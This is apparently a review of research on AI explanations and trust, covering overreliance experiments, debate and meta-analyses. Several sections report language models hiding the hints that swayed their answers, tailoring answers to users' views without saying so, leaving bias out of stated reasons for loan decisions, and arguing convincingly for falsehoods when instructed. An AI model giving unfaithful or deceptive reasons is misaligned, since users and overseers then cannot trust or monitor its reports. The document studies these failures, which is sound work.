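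Sources were the only addition that both increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. The researchers had found the linked pages to be real and relevant, which a user can't assume. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When people did click, they followed 81.7% of right answers and 63.0% of wrong ones, a right-to-wrong ratio of 1.30. When they had links but did not click, the ratio was 0.99. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful, but the results suggest that reading the sources helped more than seeing that they existed.

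Three of the 12 paragraphs written for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory paragraph, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. None of the paragraphs for right answers contained a contradiction, so participants could safely have rejected any answer whose paragraph did. Because there were only three such paragraphs, some of the gap may also be due to the particular questions.

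### Used cars and fact-checks

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally. Each participant looked at photographs and specifications for 16 cars and decided whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave advice that agreed with the verdict of three car experts 75% of the time. Half the participants also read the model's reasons.

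In *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier, 208 participants decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. One group read reasons for the verdict. Another read about the evidence that made the system more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on.

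| Experiment | What people read | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Rough likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | No reasons | 69.9% | 60.0% | 1.17 |
| | Reasons | 74.6% | 62.3% | 1.20 |
| *Show me the evidence* | No reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.05 |
| | Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.93 |
| | Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.22 |

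In the car experiment, people followed right advice 4.7 percentage points more often when it came with reasons, and wrong advice 2.3 points more often. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but Mishra and colleagues found no measurable difference between the two, so the result does not show that reasons helped people tell right advice from wrong. A modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, because only a quarter of the advice was wrong and changes in how often people followed it were harder to detect.

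Accuracy did improve, by

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 3 percentage points

which just reached significance on a one-sided test. Most of this gain came from following a mostly reliable adviser more often. If the model had been right about only a quarter of the cars, the same changes in behaviour would have *reduced* accuracy by about half a point. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, and its members would have reached 75% by accepting every recommendation without reading anything.

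Some participants also saw two extra verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but people treated it as if it were. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%, so the ratio of the two rates fell from 1.13 to 1.07. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Even in ordinary use, agreement between two verdicts from the same model would be weaker support than agreement between two independent appraisers.

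The ratios in the fact-checking experiment are much higher, at around 2, but they vary little with what people read, and the differences between the groups were not significant. One likely reason the ratios are high is that most participants looked at the evidence. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened either. The task also made caution easier, because participants who doubted the system could ask for more research. Kim and colleagues' participants could reject an answer only by committing to the opposite one.

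In the two groups given reasons, 55% and 57% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 83% in the group without reasons. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the reasons probably caused the difference. Opening fewer documents did not measurably harm their decisions, perhaps because the reasons summarised the documents and people looked further when something seemed wrong.

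Participants who trusted the system more tended to use the evidence less (r = −0.29) and the explanations more (r = 0.26). Trust accounts for only about 8% of the variation in evidence use. People who trust the system may check less, or people who checked may have found mistakes and lost trust, as one would hope. Participants rated their trust after the task, so the experiment can't separate these two possibilities.

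### Arguing for something false

The AI systems in these experiments defended wrong answers with the same kind of text as right ones. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how much more harm a wrong answer does when the AI defends it. They asked 1,192 people to rate 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then showed them an AI verdict on each statement and let them revise their ratings. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

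For false news headlines, a wrong verdict raised belief by 0.71 points, and adding reasons raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding reasons lowered it by a further 0.72. Reasons therefore increased the effect of a wrong verdict by more than 40% in both cases. Danry and colleagues had filtered the generated text for quality, so these figures are for high-quality deceptive reasons. Their paper also includes a trivia example whose labels appear to be reversed, because the accurate statement that an aircraft's black box is orange is labeled deceptive. The figures here cover only news headlines.

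Deceptive justifications also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, which is the result the paper's title refers to. The difference was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and part of the difference may come from the rating scale. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest justification but down by three after a deceptive one. The result therefore doesn't show that deceptive justifications are inherently more persuasive.

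Participants who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not measurably better protected against deceptive reasons. People who said they knew a lot about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false one when it came with deceptive reasons. People believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the reasons would not have supported the verdict even if they had been true. Danry and colleagues conclude that schools should teach people to recognise invalid arguments. This would be useful, but a valid argument can start from a false premise, and a reader needs facts to catch that.

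In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let students argue with an AI system. The students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. The main test was the fifth discussion, in which the model always argued against the student's answer.

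The first experiment tested 123 students, each on a question they had been unsure about. The model persuaded 76% of students when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood. The ratio of these rates, 0.93, is not significantly different from 1. Students were right 51% of the time before the discussion and 47% afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

Students were better judges when they knew more. The opening discussion was about a question on which the student had felt confident. Across the first two experiments, the model won 84% of these opening discussions when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.5. This fits the earlier point that the same justification can be informative for one reader and useless for another.

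A third experiment, with 420 students, compared the full discussion with a message that only stated the model's answer. This time, each student was tested on a question they had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the model's answer was wrong. The message changed 17% of students' minds, and the discussion changed 42%. Every student who changed their mind gave up a correct answer, so the arguments more than doubled the number of mistakes.

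Learning the correct answer after each discussion helped students most. Among students given this feedback, the model persuaded 21% in the fifth discussion if it had been wrong in all four earlier ones, compared with 67% if it had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, and the difference was not significant. Students who had just heard four false cases in a row apparently could not tell from the arguments that anything was wrong. Feedback also had a drawback, since two-thirds of the students who had learned to rely on a good adviser accepted its wrong answer to a question they had originally got right.

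Jones and colleagues point out that such prompt feedback is rare in practice. People often ask for advice because they don't know the answer, and they may learn the result months later or never.

### One advocate or two

The students in these experiments heard only one side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges hear both. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a text that they could read and the judge could not. The researchers swapped the order of the answers so that a judge's preference for whichever side came first would not distort the results. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% with neither.

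It is not obvious why a second advocate should help, since a judge who can't recognise one bad argument might do no better with two to choose from. Let *a* be the probability that the judge finds the case for the true answer convincing, and *b* the probability that they find the case for the false answer convincing. Suppose first that the judge hears one advocate, who is equally likely to be defending either answer, and accepts the case only if it is convincing. The judge is then right with probability

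½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + (a − b)/2

Now suppose that the judge hears both cases, picks the convincing one, and tosses a coin if both or neither convince. If the two reactions are independent, the judge is right with probability

a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

Both arrangements give the judge the same accuracy, which is 52.5% when *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.90. A second speech doesn't help if the judge considers each case in isolation. It helps if the opponent makes the false case less convincing, for example by quoting a sentence that the other side left out, or if the judge can tell which of two convincing cases is stronger. If a rebuttal lowers *b* from 0.90 to 0.30 and leaves *a* unchanged, the judge's accuracy rises to 82.5%.

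This matters because most justifications resemble the single advocate. A refused applicant reads the lender's own case and seldom has access to the file an opponent could use to rebut it. Debate also works best when one of the two answers is true. If both are false, the judge may become confident in the better-argued mistake.

### What helps people reject wrong advice

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested a system that argued against its own advice only when people seemed too trusting. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's advice, made a final decision, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

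Trust affected whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis after first reaching a different one. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

In one version, the AI added one or two reasons its answer might be wrong whenever a participant's trust rose above 8. At those moments, overreliance fell by 10% to 23% and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 8% to 20%, so participants were not just rejecting more advice indiscriminately. Showing the counterarguments every time was less effective. In another version, the AI gave reasons for its answer when trust fell below 5, and participants then rejected less of its correct advice and decided more accurately. This is good evidence that an ordinary justification can improve decisions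 when people are too sceptical to begin with.

Each group had only 20 or 30 members, and the method required people to rate their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but could not do it accurately enough. They also found that a forced ten-second pause reduced overreliance when trust was high. The pause gave people no new information, so some of the benefit of counterarguments may come from slowing people down.

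Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied such devices, which they called *cognitive forcing functions*. One of them requires people to make their own decision before they see the AI's. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, the study found that these functions reduced overreliance but required more effort. Deciding first gives people something to compare the advice with, but it is not enough on its own. The participants in Danry and colleagues' and Jones and colleagues' experiments had all answered first, and many still abandoned a correct answer.

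The effort of checking may also explain why people often fail to use the justifications they receive. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of doing so. In five studies, 731 participants tried to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Overreliance varied with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money offered, and explanations reduced it in some conditions.

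If an AI draws its proposed route on a maze, a person can quickly catch a wrong answer by seeing whether the line crosses a wall. If it describes the same route in 50 written turns, checking may take longer than solving the maze. Most of the justifications in the other experiments were more like the written turns, or worse, because participants could not check some of the claims at all.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI partners. For part of each game, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, then chose a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers for right ones 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. The players knew the question, so they could check a cited clue immediately.

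In one round, one of the team's two AI partners agreed with the team's answer and reported 95% confidence. The other gave a different answer with 80% confidence but based its explanation on the wording of the question. A player said they trusted the second partner's citation more, and the team switched to its answer, which was right. When teams relied on confidence scores to decide, they were right only 52% of the time.

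The study was observational, so Gor and colleagues caution that it cannot establish cause. For example, an AI system that reports high confidence may also write better explanations or answer easier questions. The researchers also compared the features that attracted players with those that predicted a right answer. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or shared wording with the question, while the best predictors of a right answer were coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question. Only grounding in evidence ranked in the top six for both. Training a system on the players' choices might therefore add quotations to its explanations without improving its answers.

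## Tests of whether the stated reasons are the system's own

The basic test of faithfulness is to change one input, leave everything else alone, and compare the decision and the stated reasons before and after. If a lender's letter blames a refusal on low income, a researcher could resubmit the application with a higher income, then with the original income and a different postcode. Each change has four possible results:

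| | The decision changes | The decision stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons cite the input | Evidence of faithfulness | The cited reason may have played no part |
| The reasons do not cite the input | The reasons omit a cause | Evidence of faithfulness |

The top right result needs careful interpretation, because low income may be a genuine reason for a refusal even if two defaults would be enough on their own. To see the effect of low income, the researcher would also have to remove the defaults.

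### Leaving out what people object to

Omitting a cause from an explanation matters most when people would object to that cause. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied this with a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They asked 47 law students which information such a model should use. The students most wanted it to exclude race and gender, and to include previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates.

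Next, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of them, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
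| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

The model was the same in every row. Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are very large. The differences appeared even though the researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

All three explanations matched the model's predictions in at least 97% of new cases. This is possible because other facts about a defendant correlate with race and gender, so rules that mention neither can give nearly the same results. An explanation with this kind of omission can therefore still meet Zerilli's requirement that it predict the system's outputs. Ordinary cases will rarely expose the omission, but changing only a defendant's recorded race could. In a small follow-up, six participants could request explanations from different angles, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and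 only one trusted the model.

### A justification for either decision

The students saw explanations of a whole model, while a decision subject usually receives reasons for a single case. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, asked how many individual decisions an organisation could defend if it set out to defend all of them. They used records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial program called COMPAS had scored for risk of reoffending. Their hypothetical organisation labels each defendant low-risk or high-risk and must justify the label.

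Every justification is a claim that people who share certain features with the defendant were significantly more or less likely to reoffend than defendants in general. Zhou and Joachims set three requirements.

- It must be *simple*, citing no more than two features in one version of the experiment and three in another. The figures below are for three.
- It must be *verifiable*. Anyone with the public records of 4,937 past defendants can confirm that the difference is statistically significant.
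- It must be *relevant*. The defendant has the features, and the difference supports the label.

The features could come from the defendant's juvenile record, previous convictions and current charge, but not from age, sex or race, because using those would look improper. For each of the remaining 1,235 defendants, a program searched the combinations of features and kept every combination that met the requirements.

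For 850 of these defendants, or 69%, the program found an acceptable justification for both labels. One reason is that true facts about a person can support different labels. For example, a defendant may have several previous convictions but face a charge whose defendants seldom reoffend, and the organisation can cite whichever fact suits its decision. The search also covers so many combinations that some will pass the significance test by chance, and a defendant who receives one justification has no way of knowing how many other combinations the organisation tried.

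The published counts are enough to work out a likelihood ratio. The records show who actually reoffended within two years, so one label is correct for each defendant. The program could justify the correct label for 1,133 defendants and the incorrect one for 952, which gives

ratio = (1,133 / 1,235) / (952 / 1,235) ≈ 1.19

A reader who was 80% sure of a label before seeing such a justification should be about 83% sure afterwards. This calculation assumes that mistakes are equally likely for every defendant and that any justification that meets the requirements convinces its reader. Zhou and Joachims also make the second assumption, since they did not show the justifications to anyone.

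Someone who can collect many decisions is more likely to notice a problem with the stated reasons. Suppose the organisation tells a defendant that he was labelled "low-risk" because people with no juvenile record reoffend less. An auditor looks up 100 defendants with no juvenile record and finds that the system labelled 60 low-risk and 40 high-risk. The stated reason applies to all 100, so it cannot be the whole basis for the decision. Zhou and Joachims call the share of these defendants who received the same label as he did, here 0.60, *sufficiency*, and average it over all the justifications the organisation gives.

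They also used a measure called *consistency*, which compares only people who received the same justification. It is easy to satisfy because an organisation that stays silent whenever it has no supporting justification gets a perfect score, whatever its decisions are based on.

Zhou and Joachims applied their program to COMPAS and to three artificial systems. One was always right about who would reoffend, one ranked people by race alone, and one assigned labels at random.

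| System | Decisions with a justification | Sufficiency | Sufficiency if justifications may cite race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 92% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Always right | 92% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Race alone | 88% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Random | 83% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The organisation could defend 88% of the decisions made on race alone without mentioning race. Comparing cases exposes conflicts. Even for COMPAS, the average justification also fitted many people who had received the opposite label. But the system that was always right had just as many conflicts, because any short reason leaves out other considerations and so fits some people whom the system treated differently for good cause. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold below which a score would indicate bad faith rather than simplification.

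The last column shows a more promising method, in which auditors write their own justifications and check whether they fit the decisions better. The method requires access to the cases and decisions, but not to any official explanation. Allowing race in the justifications made a large difference for the system that used it and almost none for the others. But the race-only system is an extreme case, and a system that gave race a small weight would presumably be harder to identify. Auditors must also think of the right feature and have data on it.

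### Hints planted in a language model's prompt

The basic test is easy to run on language models, because a researcher can change a few words of the prompt and read the reasoning that follows. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises an influential early example, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). Turpin and colleagues reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answer.

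In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's supposed opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. The researchers keep the cases in which the model switched to that option.
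4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

The rate was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length was not a reliable sign of openness.

Tests like this one can overstate unfaithfulness, according to a warning cited by Barez and colleagues. A hint may decide the answer even when the rest of the reasoning also contributed. These tests can also miss unfaithfulness, because a model that mentions the planted hint may still leave out influences that nobody planted.

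Another method is to alter the reasoning while keeping the question the same. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after two sentences out of ten, the other eight probably did not help to produce it. If cutting the reasoning changes the answer, the result is harder to interpret. As Barez and colleagues point out, the shortened text may be unlike anything the model would normally write, and that alone may change the answer.

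In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted new reasoning into models' reasoning traces. This reliably changed the answers, but when asked to explain the change, the models rarely mentioned the inserted passage.

### What the newer measurements add

Experiments from 2026 cover many more models and show that disclosure varies widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with the same six categories of hint on 12 open-weight models. Among 10,276 switched answers, disclosure ranged from 40% for one model to 90% for another. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly twice the earlier figure.

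This does not show that DeepSeek-R1 became more open. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. The overall rate also depended on the automated grader, with one putting it at 70% and another at 83% for the same responses. The type of hint made a larger difference. Models acknowledged hints from unauthorised access to the answer key in 79% of cases, but acknowledged claims that they had given the same answer before in only 36%.

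Young's most important result for justifications is that models acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) likewise found that in 55.4% of cases the acknowledgement appeared only in the reasoning. Someone who reads only the final answer and the reasons given there may therefore miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

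Even an acknowledgement can mislead, because a model may mention a fact without saying that it influenced the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They told 15 models about a user's outlook, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, and asked about topics such as a county vote to resettle refugees. When an answer followed the user's preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a *decision* to tailor the answer to that preference.

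All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails, and also when the information came from a software tool instead of the user's message. The gap between tool and user message ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. This matters in practice because systems that look up files and messages for their users receive much of their information through tools.

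Other results are more encouraging. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found that all of them sometimes followed simple hints without saying so. But when a hint was complex and took work to use, most models rarely relied on it without disclosing it. A model is less able to omit reasoning that it needs to write out.

### Influences that nobody planted

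A model might treat a planted hint differently from the details of a real application. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for influences that models leave out of their stated reasons for decisions about loans, job interviews and university places. Its program proposes an attribute that might matter, writes two versions of each application that differ in that attribute, and submits both to the model.

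One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other, citing the same debt-to-income ratio in both responses. It treated the ratio as a decisive problem when it refused the loan, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved it. Neither response gave religion as a reason.

One pair proves little, since a model may decide differently when it sees an identical application twice. The evidence comes from the balance over many pairs. Suppose that, out of 2,500 pairs, the model approves only the minority-religion version 200 times and only the majority-religion version 108 times. Random variation should affect both versions about equally, so the difference suggests a real effect of

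(200 − 108) / 2,500 ≈ 3.7 percentage points

These counts are invented, but the researchers did measure a 3.7-point effect for Claude Sonnet 4 over 2,500 applications. When the two decisions in a pair differed, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

Across seven models, the uncited influences detected changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 points. Those involving gender favoured women, and those involving race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. The effects are small, so the cited reasons may still account for most decisions. But borderline applicants could not learn from their letters that such a factor had decided the outcome.

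Researchers can also look for contradictions, as Zhou and Joachims did. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, this time arguing that the comparison is not meaningful for places on different continents. Either argument looks reasonable by itself, so a reader would need to see both answers to notice the contradiction.

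Such systematic contradictions occurred in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same model disclosed only a quarter of the hints it followed. A model can do very well on one test and badly on the other because the disclosure rate covers only cases in which a hint has changed the answer, while the contradiction rate covers all question pairs and counts only severe conflicts. Some contradictions may also have an innocent cause, because different wording can lead a model to recall different facts.

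In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used the basic test to explain surprising responses to ordinary prompts. In one case, a model describing a short piece of code that generates random numbers misstated their range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had evidently caused it. The researchers also warn against generalising from tests with planted hints, citing a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points in such tests but by only 2 on more general questions.

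Faithfulness is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between faithfulness and correctness across models and datasets. A model that misreports its reasons may therefore still give the right answer, which leaves room for a defence of unfaithful justifications.

### Unfaithful reasons that a reader can check

Barez and colleagues describe an analysis of what Claude 3.5 Haiku did internally when it added 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. This was an unfaithful explanation of what the model did but a good justification for the answer, since anyone can follow the method and confirm that the sum is 95.

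The same defence can apply to more important decisions. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification misdescribes how the model reached the diagnosis but may still help a doctor verify it. If the reasons are true and together establish the conclusion, their origin does not matter for that patient.

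This reply is most convincing when the check is mechanical, as when a program verifies a formal proof line by line. Young mentions a related method by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into computer code that produces the answer. The code is both checkable and the real source of the answer. But the translation can misstate the question, and much everyday reasoning cannot be turned into code. A reader can still open a cited source and see whether it supports the claim, as some of Kim and colleagues' participants did with good results.

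Being able to check a model's stated reasons doesn't help if nobody checks them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found that models sometimes solved hard mathematics problems by taking an illogical step and presenting the result as if they had proved it. The final answer was correct, but when the researchers asked about the step separately, the same model classified it as illogical. A reader impressed by the layout would accept an invalid proof.

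It also fails when a reader can check the facts but not whether they justify the decision. The applicant in the religion example could confirm the debt ratio from a bank statement, but the model used that ratio to support both a refusal and an approval. Zhou and Joachims' justifications have the same weakness. Each one passes a check against public records, but most defendants could have received one for the opposite decision. Citing a source for every fact would not help, because the disagreement is about how much weight the facts deserve and what else the decision-maker should have considered.

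Checking one decision also reveals little about the next. Suppose a doctor verifies 50 of the medical model's diagnoses and finds every justification sound. Those 50 diagnoses are well supported, and the model has a good track record. But if it works by matching patients to earlier cases, it may fail on someone unlike any of them, and the doctor won't be able to tell from the textbook reasons it gives. Barez and colleagues similarly caution that a plausible explanation can hide systematic errors that only the actual process would reveal.

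Finally, some decisions are wrong because of what caused them. A lender's rejection letter may show, with accurate figures, that an applicant's debts exceed a sensible limit. The lender has still treated the applicant unfairly if it would have approved an otherwise identical person of another religion. Checking the letter would not reveal this, but resubmitting the application with the religion changed might.

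## Meta-analyses and the measurement of trust

Individual experiments disagree about how explanations affect people, partly because they differ in task, system and participants. Meta-analyses average over these differences and give more weight to the more precise studies. Some pool studies of trust, and others pool studies of how well people decide. Evidence that explanations increase trust does not imply that they improve decisions.

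### Explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched three databases for work from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust", and kept 90 studies out of 1,305 results. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in trust that explainability accounted for, about 4%. Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in their abstract and weak in their results. The second label fits the scale they cite, where weak correlations run from 0.1 to 0.3.

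The narrow interval describes only the average. The studies themselves varied a great deal, and Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation in results (a statistic called I²) to real differences between studies instead of chance. They put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009. If those correlations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within

0.196 ± 1.96 × √0.009 ≈ 0.01 to 0.38

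For a particular system, then, explainability might have almost nothing to do with trust, or about twice as much as the average suggests.

Atf and Lewis also do not make clear what went into the average. They report that 60 of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, while the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Interviews do not normally yield a correlation coefficient, and the selection rules excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics. The 30 studies may have contained some numbers as well, but Atf and Lewis do not explain how they obtained a correlation from them. Readers cannot look up all 90 studies in the paper's reference list, which has only 53 entries.

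One of the statistics that Atf and Lewis required was composite reliability, which describes how consistently the items on a questionnaire measure the same thing. This requirement suggests that in many studies the participants rated the system's explainability as well as their trust in it. Two ratings by the same person can rise together for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Someone who likes a system may rate everything about it highly, as Everett's students seem to have done, and someone who already trusts it may find its explanations clearer. Random assignment would rule out these possibilities, but the pooled figure doesn't separate experiments from surveys.

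Even if explanations caused all of the extra trust, the correlation could not show whether the systems deserved it. If half the studies used good systems and half used bad ones, an average correlation of 0.2 could come from 0.4 for the good systems and zero for the bad, which would be an excellent result, or from the reverse.

A weak correlation leaves plenty of room for other influences on trust. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that gave residents a tool for tracking their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how the tool calculated its figures, but it had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers, not a company seeking profit, had made it.

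### Explanations and performance

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles that measured whether people made correct decisions. Haag included only experiments that put different people in different conditions, because someone who works first without explanations and then with them may improve through practice alone. The results are standardised mean differences (SMDs):

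SMD = (average score with explanations − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation of scores

| Comparison | Participants | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these differences amount to about 8 and 1.4 percentage points. The first comparison includes the effect of the advice itself, so only the second measures what explanations add.

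Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist, which covers issues such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they might have reported results selectively. For explained advice compared with advice alone, the SMD was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15). Only four of the 33 studies in the 27 articles had a high risk, so this trend depends partly on a few studies. It also did not appear in the comparison with no advice, where gains were larger in low-risk studies than in the others, though not significantly.

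The effect of adding explanations did not differ significantly by explanation type. The SMD was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe how a case would have to change to get a different answer. These estimates are too imprecise to establish that the types work equally well, with the interval for counterfactuals running from −0.26 to 0.21. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task may matter more than its type.

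None of these three types is a written argument that a decision is right, so applying the result to justifications requires some caution. However, the experiments with generated reasons described earlier also found small or uncertain gains in accuracy.

The estimate has changed little as evidence has accumulated. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles and found an SMD of 0.07 for explained advice over advice alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag's larger collection moved the average by 0.02 and made the interval much narrower. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated that the true effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations could do substantial harm in one setting and substantial good in another, even with an average close to zero.

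Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and found that the combinations did worse on average. This is compatible with Haag's result of 0.52, because advice from a good system can help people a great deal even if they still do worse than the system alone.

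### How trust can rise while performance barely moves

Trust can affect performance only if it changes behaviour, which it may not do. For example, a planner who can see the whole rota on screen can come to like a program's reasons but still accept the same suggestions as before. If behaviour does change, people may follow more advice, both right and wrong, so that the gains and losses largely cancel out.

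In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured trust and performance together. Participants looked at photographs of 24 meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. For half of the session it listed the main ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half it showed four meals presented as similar. Sixty-five people saw both kinds of explanation.

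| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
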